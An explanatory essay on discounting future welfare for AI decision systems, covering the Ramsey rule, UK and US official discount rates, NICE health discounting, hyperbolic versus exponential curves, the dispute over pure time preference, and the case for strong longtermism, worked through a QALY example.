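# Whether AI decision systems should discount uncertain future value against known present welfare

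## The question and the three meanings of discounting

Discounting means giving a future benefit less weight than the same benefit would have today. Governments discount when they compare a flood wall with a tax cut, and engineers discount when they train software to pursue rewards, usually for reasons that have little to do with ethics. Discounting matters for AI systems that rank patients for scarce treatment, advise officials or spend a budget, because they will often have to choose between a near, well-measured benefit and one that may be far larger but is distant, improbable or hard to estimate. Economists and philosophers disagree about whether such systems should discount the distant benefit, and by how much.

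### A choice between two health programmes

Suppose a health authority uses an AI system to choose between two programmes, and the budget covers only one. Option A is a tested treatment that yields 100 QALYs this year. A QALY, or quality-adjusted life year, is one year of life in full health or the equivalent, such as two years at half of full health. Option B is medical research that its planners estimate has a 1% chance of yielding 1,000,000 QALYs in 50 years and a 99% chance of yielding nothing.

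The usual way to value a gamble is by its expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, and add up the results. For B that gives 1% of 1,000,000, or 10,000 QALYs, a hundred times as much as A. Delay enters through the present value, which is the amount today that would count for as much as the later benefit. At a discount rate of r a year, a benefit X that arrives in t years has a present value of

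X / (1 + r)^t

At 3.5% a year, a rate in the range that governments use, B is worth about 1,790 QALYs after 50 years of discounting, still far more than A. At 10%, B is worth about 85 QALYs, less than A. The two options are equal near 9.65%, the rate at which 50 years of discounting divides a value by 100. Long delays make the result very sensitive to the rate. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, points out that at 3% or more, a benefit 100 years away keeps well under a tenth of its weight, and one 200 years away keeps almost none.

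If the planners were wrong and the true chance of success is 0.01%, B's expected value falls to 100 QALYs, the same as A's before discounting. Any discount rate above zero then favours A, whereas if the 1% estimate is right, any rate below 9.65% favours B. For rates between zero and 9.65%, the choice therefore depends on which probability is correct.

B can therefore be discounted for its delay, its probability, or a lack of confidence in its estimate. The delay would remain even if the research were certain to succeed, since patients would still wait 50 years. The discount for probability reflects the 99% chance that the research produces nothing. Confidence concerns how reliable the 1% estimate is. An estimate of 1% based on the record of several hundred similar programmes gives the same expected value as a committee's guess of 1%, though few people would trust them equally. Economists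 call uncertainty about the probabilities themselves ambiguity. An authority that considered 1% and 0.01% equally likely to be the true probability could average them and value B at 5,050 QALYs, but whether averaging deals adequately with an unreliable estimate is disputed.

Everyday English uses "discount" for all of these, but an authority that raised the discount rate to cover its doubts about B would correct by the wrong amount at almost every date. If planners of this sort overstate their chances a hundredfold, a rate of 9.65% makes the right correction only at 50 years. Applied to an equally overstated programme that pays off in 5 years, it removes about 37% of the value when it should remove 99%. At 100 years, it divides the value by 10,000 instead of 100. It would also reduce the value of distant benefits that nobody doubts, such as the protection in old age from a vaccine with a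 long and good record.

### How one rate came to cover several motives

*Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) traces the habit of using a single discount rate to a five-page article that the economist Paul Samuelson published in 1937. Earlier writers had explained impatience by a mixture of motives. In 1834, for example, John Rae cited both the uncertainty of human life and the excitement of a pleasure within reach. Samuelson combined these motives into one parameter and disavowed any connection between his model and welfare. Economists adopted the model anyway, largely because it was simple and resembled compound interest.

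Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a future consequence, including doubt that it will happen, and "time preference" for the narrower preference for having a given amount of well-being sooner. Philosophers usually add the word "pure". Pure time preference means giving welfare less weight only because it comes later, after accounting for growth and risk. Toby Ord, in *Robust Longterm Comparisons*, similarly describes its rate as the reduction applied to a benefit simply because of its date. An authority with no pure time preference could still discount B because the research might fail.

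Experiments on people seldom isolate pure time preference. In one that Frederick and colleagues describe, respondents imagined going to collect money they had earned and being told that a "financially solid" institute was temporarily short of funds. They then named the later sum that would make up for waiting. Their answers implied discount rates between 9% and 60% a year, but they could reasonably have doubted that the institute would pay, and they had also lived through three-digit inflation. Frederick and colleagues think it possible that no pure time preference would remain after correcting for these factors.

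Another experiment in their review varied the probability directly. Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma offered one group 100 Dutch florins immediately or 110 in a month, and 82% took the immediate money. A different group chose between a 50% chance of each sum at the same dates, and only 39% preferred the immediate option. Halving both probabilities leaves the ratio of the expected values unchanged, so much of what looked like impatience was probably a preference for certainty.

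*A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* found no significant correlation between how steeply people discounted delayed rewards and how steeply they discounted improbable ones. However, people who discounted delayed rewards more steeply tended to think those rewards were less likely to arrive. A measured "time preference" can therefore be partly a belief about risk, so anyone who copies it into an AI system as a value may be copying that belief too.

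### When risk acts like a discount rate

Probability behaves like delay in one case, when risk builds up with waiting, and this explains much of the confusion. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* gives the examples of a food store that a rival animal may raid and a loan on which the debtor may default. The hazard rate is the yearly chance that such an event prevents the benefit from ever arriving.

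Let the hazard rate be h in every year. The benefit survives one year with probability 1 − h, two years with probability (1 − h)^2, and t years with probability (1 − h)^t. A benefit X due in t years then has an expected value of

X × (1 − h)^t

Discounting the same benefit at rate r gives X × (1/(1 + r))^t. The two expressions are equal at every date if 1 − h = 1/(1 + r). A discount rate of 3.5% therefore has the same effect as a hazard rate of about 3.4% a year. For option B, that amounts to assuming an 82% chance that a war, a rival cure or some other event will wipe out the benefit within 50 years, on top of the 99% chance that the research fails. If the planners' 1% already allows for such events, an authority that also includes them in its discount rate counts them twice.

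*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019), a machine learning paper, states the same result in continuous time. It defines the hazard as the rate at which the logarithm of the survival probability falls. If the hazard is constant at λ, the chance of surviving to time t is e^(−λt). A learning agent multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, for each time step of delay. When γ = e^(−λ), γ^t equals the chance of surviving to time t, so γ can be read as the probability that the task continues for another step.

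The equivalence fails when the hazard changes over time. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) gives the general rule, which is that the chance of survival is e raised to minus the total hazard, integrated over the whole wait. For example, a research programme might face a hazard of 5% a year for its first ten years, while its funders may still lose patience, and 0.5% a year afterwards. By year 50 the total is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, and the chance of survival is about 50%. A constant hazard of 1.4% a year gives the same chance at year 50, but it gives 87% at year 10, where the programme's real chance is 61%, and 25% at year 100, where the real chance is 39%. The chance of lasting another year stays the same as a benefit ages only if the hazard is constant, so no constant rate fits this programme at every date.

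### Exponential and hyperbolic discounting

Exponential discounting multiplies a benefit's value by the same factor for each year of delay. Hyperbolic discounting divides the value by 1 + kt, where t is the delay in years and k sets the degree of impatience, so each year of delay reduces the remaining value by a smaller percentage than the year before.

The difference shows up as a preference reversal. Frederick and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. A hyperbolic curve with k = 0.2 per day produces this reversal. Tomorrow's $110 is worth 110/1.2, or $91.67, which is less than the $100 available now. If both payments are delayed by 30 days, the $100 is worth 100/7, or $14.29, and the $110 is worth 110/7.2, or $15.28. An exponential discounter with the same impatience over the first day would value the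 later payment at about 92% of the earlier one however far away the two payments were, and so would never switch. A health authority that discounted hyperbolically from the date of each new budget could plan to fund long-term research in ten years, then spend the money on quick treatments instead.

People's answers often look hyperbolic. In a 1981 study by Richard Thaler, the typical respondent wanted $20 in a month, $50 in a year or $100 in ten years in place of $15 now. Those answers imply yearly discount rates of 345%, 120% and 19%. The evidence for this pattern is weaker over the decades that matter for option B. When Frederick and colleagues compared studies with average horizons longer than a year, they found no sign that discount rates kept falling. Most reversals come from people who answered both questions in one sitting, so they do not directly show anyone changing their mind as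 a date approached.

A hyperbolic curve can also be sensible. Fedus and colleagues reproduce a 1998 result by the biologist Peter Sozou for a hazard that is constant but unknown. If the possible hazards follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the expected chance of survival to time t is exactly 1/(1 + kt). Suppose the authority knows that B's benefit faces a continuous hazard of 3.5% a year. The benefit then has about a 17% chance of surviving 50 years, and B is worth roughly 1,740 QALYs. If 3.5% is only the mean of the possible hazards, the chance rises to about 36% and B is worth roughly 3,640. This is because the benefit has almost no chance of lasting 50 years under a high hazard, so nearly all of the average chance of survival comes from the low ones. Uncertainty about the hazard therefore makes the distant benefit more valuable, whereas a cautious official who raised the discount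 rate "to allow for uncertainty" would make it less valuable.

This kind of curve doesn't force anyone to abandon a plan either. Schultheis and colleagues show that the estimate of an unknown hazard falls the longer the benefit survives. An agent that updates its estimate this way multiplies the survival chances of two dated benefits by the same number, so their order doesn't change. The order can reverse only if the agent restarts the original curve each day, as though it had learned nothing from the wait.

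### Where the discount sits in an AI system

A scoring algorithm turns facts about a patient or a project into a number and ranks the candidates by it. Its discount is part of the formula, sometimes as a yearly rate and sometimes as a horizon, the latest time at which the system counts the consequences of its choice. Anyone who has the formula can check that a score with a ten-year horizon would give option B no points, however likely it is to succeed.

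In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the highest total reward. Schultheis and colleagues give three reasons for discounting later rewards by a factor γ: it keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task has no end, it pushes the agent towards shorter paths, and it can represent the chance that the task stops. Fedus and colleagues add that γ affects how stably the agent learns, and that researchers have come to tune it like any other training setting. Engineers can choose γ for these reasons without making a judgement about the welfare of future people, but their choice still determines how far ahead the agent looks. The effect of γ also depends on the length of the time step. At γ = 0.99, a reward 50 years away keeps about 61% of its weight if steps are yearly, while a reward one year away keeps less than 3% if steps are daily.

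Officials cannot look up such a number for a language model that advises a ministry or acts for it through other software. Any discount factor in the model's training applied to steps of text, not years of life, so researchers have to infer a time preference from the model's choices. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) does this by using forced choices between two options that differ in reward and delay, then fitting a discount function to the answers. But a model's choices may not follow any orderly function. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested a range of models on choices between smaller, sooner sums and larger, later ones. A consistent discounter would choose the later sum more often as the premium grew and less often as the delay lengthened. Most of the models, including several built to reason before answering, did not show that pattern.

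## The case for a positive discount rate

Finance ministries, unlike language models, publish and explain the discount rates they use. They discount mainly because they expect future people to be richer, so an extra pound will do them less good than it would do people today, and because something may go wrong in the meantime. A small part of the rate reflects impatience, or pure time preference, and the main ethical dispute is over that part.

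### The Ramsey rule

The standard formula goes back to a 1928 article by Frank Ramsey, a mathematician and philosopher at Cambridge. Suppose a government wants to maximise total welfare over time. Let c_t be the average person's consumption at time t, and u(c_t) the welfare it brings. The government multiplies welfare at time t by e^(−δt), where δ is the rate of pure time preference. An extra pound at time t then adds

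e^(−δt) × u′(c_t)

where u′ is marginal utility, the extra welfare from one more pound. Economists usually assume that marginal utility equals c^(−μ). The exponent μ is the elasticity of marginal utility: when consumption rises by 1%, the value of an extra pound falls by about μ%. If consumption grows at a steady rate g, then c_t = c_0 × e^(gt), and a pound at time t has this value relative to a pound now:

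e^(−δt) × e^(−μgt) = e^(−(δ + μg)t)

A pound therefore loses weight at the rate

r = δ + μg

With μ = 1, someone twice as rich gains half as much from an extra pound. At 2% growth, consumption doubles in about 35 years, so a pound in 35 years does half as much good as a pound today even if δ is zero. If people were going to be poorer, μg would be negative, which would make an extra pound count for more the later it arrived. However, the growth term applies to money, and an extra year of healthy life may do as much good for a rich person as for a poor one.

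HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) works the UK's long-standing rate of 3.5% through this rule. It sets δ at 0.5%, μ at 1 and g at 2%, then adds 1% for catastrophic risk, written L, to cover disruptions that project appraisals normally leave out:

0.5% + 1 × 2% + 1% = 3.5%

More than half of the rate comes from expected growth, and only a seventh from pure time preference.

### The rates in force in Britain and the United States

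The Treasury has since cut the rate. It had commissioned a review from two economists, Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, who found that the growth figure was out of date, since it reflected average growth between 1949 and 1999. They also thought μ too low. The table sets their estimates beside the old ones. (The Green Book is the Treasury's manual for judging public spending.)

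| Component | Old rate | Freeman and Groom |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (δ) | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Elasticity of marginal utility (μ) | 1 | 1.25 |
| Growth in consumption (g) | 2% | 1.5% |
| Adjustment for rare economic disasters | none | −0.5% |
| Risk (L) | 1% | 1% |
| Total | 3.5% | 2.875% |

Without L, the new figures give 1.875%. Freeman and Groom raised this to 2% after comparing it with the real yield on government bonds, other countries' guidance and a survey of stakeholders, then added L to reach a headline rate of 3%. They call the Ramsey rule a pragmatic simplification and warn against taking it too literally.

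The two risk entries in the table have opposite effects on the rate. The possibility of a severe slump makes safe savings more valuable, which lowers the rate. L raises it, but Freeman and Groom justify L differently from the Treasury. They argue that most public projects produce their largest benefits in good times, when people are already well off and an extra pound matters less, so those benefits should be discounted at a somewhat higher rate. Pandemic preparedness is most useful in bad times, and for projects of that kind they recommend an L of −0.5% and a total rate of 1.5%.

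The Treasury announced the cut in September 2026, and the chancellor confirmed it in the October Budget. The University of York (2026) reported that ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and that they will now review the rate every five years. According to a minister's reply in UK Parliament's *Chagos Islands* (2026), the change in the discount rate altered the net present value of a 99-year treaty with Mauritius but left the payments at £101 million a year in today's money.

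American rates have moved the other way. The 2003 version of Circular A-4, the White House's guidance on analysing regulations, asks agencies to report results at both 3% and 7%. In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced both rates with 2%, falling slowly to 1.1% for effects in the late 2100s. The White House budget office rescinded that version in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 text, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* traces the reversal to President Trump's executive order on deregulation. In April the office's director also restored the 1992 guidance on federal programmes, which has a base rate of 7% (Vought 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*).

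A benefit of $1 million in 50 years is worth about $372,000 today at 2%, $228,000 at 3% and $34,000 at 7%. The 7% rate is an estimate of what private investors would have earned with the money, not a result of the Ramsey rule. It is used because a regulation may displace private investment. The lost return can be a real cost, but its size depends on how much investment the regulation displaces, and a 7% rate removes 97% of a benefit 50 years away even if the regulation displaces none.

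### How health bodies discount

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund, discounts both costs and quality-adjusted life years at 3.5% in its standard analysis. Its committees may consider 1.5% for both if the treatment is for people who would otherwise die or live with very severe impairment, is likely to restore them to full or nearly full health, and is likely to have benefits that last a very long time. The committee must also find it highly plausible that the benefits will last, and check that the analysis accounts for money the health service couldn't recover if the treatment failed.

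If a cure gives one patient an extra QALY every year for 50 years, the last of those years has a weight of 0.18 at a discount rate of 3.5% and 0.47 at 1.5%. The 50 years add up to 23.5 discounted QALYs at the higher rate and 35 at the lower. If the cure costs £1 million at the outset, that is about £42,600 per QALY at the higher rate and £28,600 at the lower, so a health service that would pay up to £35,000 per QALY would buy the cure only at the lower rate. NICE's conditions can therefore decide whether a treatment is bought, and they include a judgement about confidence. A committee that doubts whether the benefit will last must keep the higher rate, which reduces the value of the distant years even if the benefit does last.

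NICE's standard discount rate equals the Treasury's old headline rate, but the reasoning behind it is unclear. In *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, a November 2026 discussion from York Health Economics Consortium, Hayden Holmes asked whether the rate rests purely on society's time preference. Holmes pointed out that nobody can save or trade health as they do money, and thought many people would accept slightly worse health now to be healthier in old age. If so, people don't always want health sooner. But these choices concern one person's own life, so they don't settle how to weigh one patient's health now against another's in 50 years.

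The Treasury's February 2026 guidance discounted effects on health and life at 1.5%, lower than its standard rate. It left out the 2% for growth because HM Treasury reasoned that an additional year of life does not bring less welfare as incomes rise. *FCERM grant in aid discount rates price indices and capping*, official guidance for flood projects in England, shows that a benefit of £1 a year for 100 years came to £29.81 at the old standard rates and £54.36 at the old health rates. An engineer appraising a flood wall would use the first figure for damage to houses and the second for risk to life.

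### Should health and money have the same rate?

In 1977 Milton Weinstein and William Stason argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that analysts should discount health at the same rate as costs. If £20,000 buys one QALY in any year, a QALY in 40 years is worth £20,000 in 40 years. At a discount rate of 3.5%, that sum is worth about £5,050 today, which buys about a quarter of a QALY. A QALY in 40 years is therefore worth about a quarter of a QALY now, so health is discounted at the same 3.5% as money. Their argument is that using two different rates gives inconsistent answers as long as health and money exchange at a fixed price, not that later health matters less.

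Emmett Keeler and Shan Cretin described one such inconsistency in 1983, now often called the postponement paradox. Suppose a programme costs £20,000 and yields one QALY in the year it runs, and an authority discounts costs at 3.5% but health at 1.5%. Running the programme now costs £20,000 per QALY. If the authority delays it by ten years, the cost has a present value of £14,180 and the benefit counts as 0.86 QALYs, which makes about £16,450 per QALY. With a 50-year delay, the figure is about £7,540. Each further year of delay improves the ratio, so an authority seeking the best ratio would never start the programme.

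Both arguments assume that the price of a QALY stays fixed. As people grow richer they usually pay more for health, and in 2001 the economists Hugh Gravelle and Dave Smith showed what follows. If the money value of a QALY grows at 2% a year, a QALY t years away has a present value of

v × (1.02)^t / (1.035)^t

where v is its value today. This is nearly the same as discounting health at 1.5%. Weinstein and Stason's method of converting health into money and back then yields a lower rate for health than for money, with no inconsistency.

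Growth in the value of health also removes the case for postponing a programme forever, though some delays can remain attractive. Suppose a QALY is worth £30,000 today and its value grows at 2%, while the programme costs £20,000 whenever it runs. Running it today gives a net benefit of £10,000. The present value of the net benefit rises to about £12,400 for a delay of 23 years, then falls towards zero. An authority that could run the programme only once might therefore still want to wait. Health services seldom face that choice, because treating this year's patients doesn't stop them from treating next year's, and waiting leaves this year's patients untreated.

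Freeman and Groom recommend converting health effects into money in each year, letting the value of health grow over time, and then discounting at the ordinary rate. With the old ordinary rate of 3.5%, growth of 2% a year reproduces the separate health rate almost exactly. The result depends heavily on the growth figure, however. At the new 3% rate, a QALY in 50 years has a weight of 0.61 if growth is 2% and 0.48 if growth is 1.5%. Freeman and Groom accept about 2% as a default and ask for a proper estimate.

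This method won't help a system that counts QALYs without pricing them. Such a system can't account for growth in the value of health separately, so it must use a lower discount rate or leave the growth out. NICE leaves it out by discounting QALYs at 3.5%, which is hard to justify unless the amount NICE will pay for a QALY stays flat for decades.

The Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates how much health the world loses to each disease and injury, no longer discounts future years of life. Its early editions discounted them at 3%. The researchers dropped this in the 2010 edition after consulting economists and philosophers, because the study is meant to measure how much health people lose, and a lost year is the same length whenever it falls. The change greatly increased the years counted as lost when someone dies young. A death at birth counted as 86 lost years in the 2010 edition,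 compared with about 31 with 3% discounting.

Christopher Murray, who led the study from its beginning, had earlier defended discounting by pointing to its effect on research spending. If future health counts in full, a programme with some chance of eradicating a disease benefits every later generation, and a health service might have to spend its whole budget on such programmes and none on today's patients. Option B, the research programme with a 1% chance of success, raises the same worry on a small scale. Discounting avoids that conclusion by reducing the value of all later health, including health that today's patients will enjoy in old age. A measure of lost health doesn't have to solve this problem because it doesn't allocate a budget, but a system that uses its figures to make spending decisions does. The system's designers should know that those figures are undiscounted.

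### Why uncertainty lowers the rate for the distant future

The UK's discount rates are lower for more distant years. Under the February 2026 guidance, the standard rate was 3.5% for the first 30 years, 3% up to year 75 and 2.5% up to year 125. Each rate applied only to the years in its band, so a benefit in year 50 was discounted at 3.5% for 30 years and 3% for 20, giving it a weight of 0.197. A flat 3.5% rate would give a weight of 0.179.

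The economist Martin Weitzman gave the best-known argument for a discount rate that falls with delay in 1998. Nobody knows what the right discount rate will be over the next few centuries. Suppose it is either 1% or 5%, with equal probability, and stays constant. The expected present value of a future pound is the average of its two possible present values, and the constant rate that would give this average is lower for longer delays.

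| Delay | Value of £1 at 1% | Value of £1 at 5% | Average | Equivalent constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | £0.990 | £0.952 | £0.971 | 2.96% |
| 50 years | £0.608 | £0.087 | £0.348 | 2.14% |
| 100 years | £0.370 | £0.008 | £0.189 | 1.68% |
| 200 years | £0.137 | £0.0001 | £0.068 | 1.35% |

After 200 years, nearly all of the average value comes from the 1% case rather than the 5% case. An official who averaged the two rates first and discounted at 3% would value the pound at £0.0027, about 1/25 of the correct value. The same arithmetic applies to an unknown hazard rate.

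Christian Gollier, another economist, found a difficulty in this by calculating what a pound invested now will grow to, instead of what a future pound is worth now. After 100 years it becomes £2.70 at 1% or £131.50 at 5%. The average is about £67, which corresponds to a constant rate of 4.3%. So the same uncertainty gives a rate of 1.7% or 4.3%, depending on whether one averages present or future values. Gollier and Weitzman resolved this in 2010 by weighting each case by how much people in it would value an extra pound. The two calculations then agree, and the discount rate falls with time if high or low returns tend to persist.

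Freeman and Groom used British consumption data from 1830 to 2025 to estimate how far uncertainty about growth lowers the discount rate. Ordinary ups and downs in growth were too small and brief to lower it much. Only uncertainty about the economy's long-run growth path, such as the possibility of a lasting slowdown, had a strong effect. They recommend a rate of 3% for the first 30 years, 2.5% up to year 75 and 2.25% up to year 125. They advise against using a schedule beyond that, because small errors in the rate compound. The gap between 3% and 3.5% changes a benefit's value by about 27% after 50 years and by a factor of 2.6 after 200.

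### The dispute over pure time preference

These rates consist mostly of what Barrett calls practical, as opposed to moral, discounting. A practical discount counts a future benefit for less because it will do less good or may never arrive, but still treats later people's welfare as equally important. A moral discount gives their welfare itself less weight. Only the δ term in the Ramsey rule is moral. The Treasury's 0.5% gives welfare 100 years away a weight of 0.61, and welfare 500 years away a weight of 0.08.

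Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, held that when someone lives can't affect the value of their happiness from an impartial point of view. Ramsey thought pure time preference "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on weak imagination. He would have set the term for it in the Ramsey formula to zero. CETEx, a research centre at the London School of Economics, urged the Treasury to set it to zero in its submission to the 2026 review.

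In 1992, the economist Tyler Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit made the most detailed case against discounting for time itself. They argued that none of the reasons people offer for a discount rate is about time. Later benefits may be less likely, go to richer people, or cost us the return on an investment, but each of these can also apply to a near benefit and may not apply to a distant one, so an analyst should allow for each where it occurs. They also compared time with space. Nobody thinks an injury matters less for each mile between the victim and the person who caused it, and they saw no better reason to discount by the year.

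In *The only ethical argument for positive δ?*, Andreas Mogensen bases an argument for a positive discount rate on kinship. Under common-sense morality, parents may favour their own children over strangers. The people alive today, as a group, are more closely related to the next generation than to any later one, and the relation weakens with each generation. Mogensen argues that governments deciding on behalf of the whole present generation may therefore give each generation somewhat less weight than the one before.

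Kinship gives a reason to discount by generation, and date is only a rough proxy for kinship. A patient who receives NICE's hypothetical cure at 20 is no more distantly related to anyone at 70, so kinship gives no reason to discount that patient's later years. Cowen and Parfit had anticipated part of this argument. They allowed that people may favour those close to them when they hand out benefits, but not when they impose serious harms. For example, people may spend more on their own grandchildren, but may not leave leaking nuclear waste that would harm a stranger's.

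Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, defends a bolder view called Robust Temporalism, which holds that nearness in time always strengthens certain duties, including the duty to save lives, whether or not it comes with kinship or anything else. In Lloyd's main example, a person locked in a bunker with two missiles can disarm only one. The first will kill 5,000 people in five days, and the second will kill 6,000 in seventy years. Many people Lloyd asked thought it right to disarm the first. A moral discount rate of about 0.26% a year would make the two options equal, so the Treasury's 0.5% would favour disarming the first.

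The example doesn't isolate time as well as it seems to. Over seventy years, someone could find the bunker, or the town could move. Lloyd stipulates little technical or social progress, but readers may still hope for a rescue, and then they are discounting for probability rather than time. The florin experiment that Frederick and colleagues described had the same problem, since much of the participants' apparent impatience disappeared when the near payment was no longer certain.

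Lloyd also re-examines a 2003 survey by the psychologist Shane Frederick, which critics of discounting often cite. In that survey, 64% of respondents judged a death from pollution in 100 years to be as bad as one next year. Lloyd answers that two deaths can be equally bad even if we have a stronger duty to prevent the nearer one. Other answers in the survey support him better. The median respondent thought that a programme would have to save 324 lives in 100 years to match one that saves 100 lives this year, which implies a discount rate of about 1.2% a year. And 54% preferred a programme that saves 100 people now and 50 in 25 years to one that saves 55 now and 105 in 25 years, although the first saves ten fewer lives in total. Frederick himself suspected that respondents had taken the questions as a cue to discount and had doubted whether the later lives would be saved. On this evidence,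 people may well have some moral time preference, but nobody has measured it cleanly.

Lloyd compares nearness in time with family and nationality, which many philosophers accept as grounds for special obligations, and argues that if those relations can strengthen a duty, nearness in time might as well. Critics can reply that families share lives and compatriots share institutions, while two strangers five days apart may have nothing in common except being close in time. Lloyd also holds that moral discounting is plausible only if the weight levels off above zero, however long the delay. An exponential discount keeps shrinking the weight towards zero, so even the most committed defence of pure time preference doesn't support the constant δ that governments use. Over very long periods, Lloyd's weighting would protect future people far better.

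Governments have treated the question as open. For projects lasting more than 50 years, the Treasury's February guidance asked officials to repeat the calculation with δ, the rate of pure time preference, set to zero. A £1,000 benefit 100 years away was worth about £51 with pure time preference and £77 without it, so δ alone reduced its present value by about £26. Freeman and Groom kept δ at 0.5% but conceded that good estimates are scarce and that zero is also plausible. Instead of the second calculation, they would have officials publish the undiscounted benefits for each period so that ministers can openly discuss fairness between generations.

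### What an AI system can take from official rates

Which parts of an official rate a system needs depends on the units it counts in. The full rate suits a small public project whose benefits come in pounds over a few decades, to people whose incomes grow at about the expected pace. A system that counts QALYs or lives should take out the growth term, as the Treasury did for its health rate, unless it lets the money value of health grow separately. Doing both would overcorrect, because raising the value of each QALY by 2% a year and also applying the 1.5% health rate would give later health an effective discount rate of about −0.5%.

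The shift in the meaning of L makes it easier to count risk twice. The old 1% covered existential risk, individual mortality and obsolescence in unspecified amounts. Suppose a system already estimates a 1% yearly chance that better medicine will make a programme obsolete, and then applies a discount rate that includes L for the same reason. Counting the risk twice reduces a benefit 50 years away to 37% of its value, while counting it once would reduce it to 61%. Freeman and Groom would move obsolescence into the estimate of benefits and keep L for the tendency of projects to yield the most in good times. A developer who copies the number needs to know which meaning it has.

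None of these rates reflects how reliable an estimate is, which matters more for option B than the choice of rate. B is worth about 4,750 QALYs today at the 1.5% health rate and 340 at the American 7%, so it beats option A's 100 across the whole range if the planners' guess of 1% is right. If that guess is wrong, a ministry could make the wrong decision however carefully it chose between 3% and 3.5%. A fixed horizon is even cruder than a discount rate. The five-year cap in UK liver allocation gives no weight to survival beyond five years, while every rate in the Green Book would give it some.

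Official rates also assume that a project is too small to change the wider economy. The Ramsey rule takes growth as given, so it can't properly value a programme that would speed up growth or prevent a collapse. For such projects, and for nuclear waste and anything else that lasts well over a century, Freeman and Groom advise the Treasury to estimate the effects on welfare directly. An AI system that advises on these projects would have to do the same for each period, and set out its assumptions about growth, survival and the weight of later people separately so that officials can change them.

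## The case for counting the far future in full

If a death in 500 years matters as much as a death today, the interests of future people may outweigh those of people alive now, because there may be far more of them. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermism holds that our actions' effect on the long-run future is the most important thing about them. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend the stronger view in *The case for strong longtermism*.

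Counting the future in full means setting pure time preference to zero while still weighting outcomes by their probability. Option B, the medical research programme, then keeps its full expected value of 10,000 QALYs, compared with 100 for option A. B is a modest case by longtermist standards, because its benefits arrive in 50 years and Greaves and MacAskill start the far future about 100 years after the decision.

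### The argument for strong longtermism

Greaves and MacAskill compare the most good that money can do within about a century with the most it can do after that. If the later benefits are many times larger, the best options overall will be close to the best for the far future. The argument depends on premises about how to value outcomes, how many people there will be, whether anyone can predictably affect them, and how much that costs.

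They assume that value is the sum of everyone's welfare and rank options by expected value. They then relax these assumptions and find that most don't matter much. Risk aversion, for example, seems to strengthen their case, because the spending they recommend mostly guards against catastrophes. But they can hardly do without zero pure time preference, and they concede that even a modest positive rate would defeat the argument. They describe zero as close to a consensus among moral philosophers, though in a survey they cite, only 38% of economists with expertise in discounting agreed.

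For the number of future people, they take a set of scenarios from another researcher.

| Where people live | Duration in centuries | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, for about as long as a typical mammal species lasts | 10^4 | 10^10 | 10^14 |
| The Solar System | 10^8 | 10^19 | 10^27 |
| The Milky Way | 10^11 | 10^25 | 10^36 |
| The Milky Way, with conscious digital minds | 10^11 | 10^34 | 10^45 |

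The largest scenarios account for most of the expected number of future lives, even if they are very unlikely. A 0.01% chance of settling the Milky Way adds 10^32 expected lives, whereas a 50% chance that nobody lives after us only halves the total. Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate is at least 10^24. They also run the argument with 10^18 and 10^14, and the lower figure excludes space settlement and digital minds.

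A large future is irrelevant if nothing done today changes it, and the effects of most actions do seem to fade. Greaves and MacAskill reply that some states of the world last a very long time once they begin. Extinction is the clearest example, and a dictatorship that used advanced AI to put down every rebellion might be another. An action that shifts the odds between two such states has effects that last as long as the states do.

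The remaining premise concerns the cost of reducing the risk of extinction or a comparable disaster. As a rough upper limit on the near-term good that money can do, they use bednets against malaria, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. The table compares this figure with their estimates for reducing the risk of such disasters.

| Lives saved or added per $100 | If 10^24 future lives | If 10^18 | If 10^14 |
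|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets (near-term effects only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| NASA's past survey of large asteroids | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety research and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

With 10^24 future lives, every other row beats bednets by a factor of at least ten million. With 10^14, pandemic spending does slightly worse than bednets and further asteroid detection does far worse. Of the options left to fund, only AI safety still clearly beats bednets, and its estimate has the weakest evidence. Greaves and MacAskill assume that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is at least 0.1%, and that $1 billion would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. They acknowledge having no hard data for these numbers. They also list doubts about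 predicting the far future and about basing decisions on tiny chances of vast benefits among the weakest points in their case.

The Treasury's 0.5% rate of pure time preference makes little difference to the value of a flood wall, but it reverses the result for the smallest population. If the 10^14 lives are spread evenly over a million years, discounting at 0.5% a year reduces their weighted total to about 2 × 10^10. AI safety then falls from 100 lives per $100 to about 0.02, slightly below bednets.

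### What is best and what we ought to do

An act can produce the best outcome without being a duty. Giving a kidney to a stranger may be an example. Greaves and MacAskill therefore separate two claims. The first, about value, is that the best options are those that do the most for the far future. The second, about obligation, is that we ought to choose those options.

To get from one to the other, they argue that people ought to choose a near-best option when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is comparatively small, and the choice breaks no serious moral rule. They think decisions about where to give money or which career to enter often meet these conditions. They also leave room for firm limits, denying that good long-term results would justify the guillotine and allowing that parents may always be permitted to save their own child.

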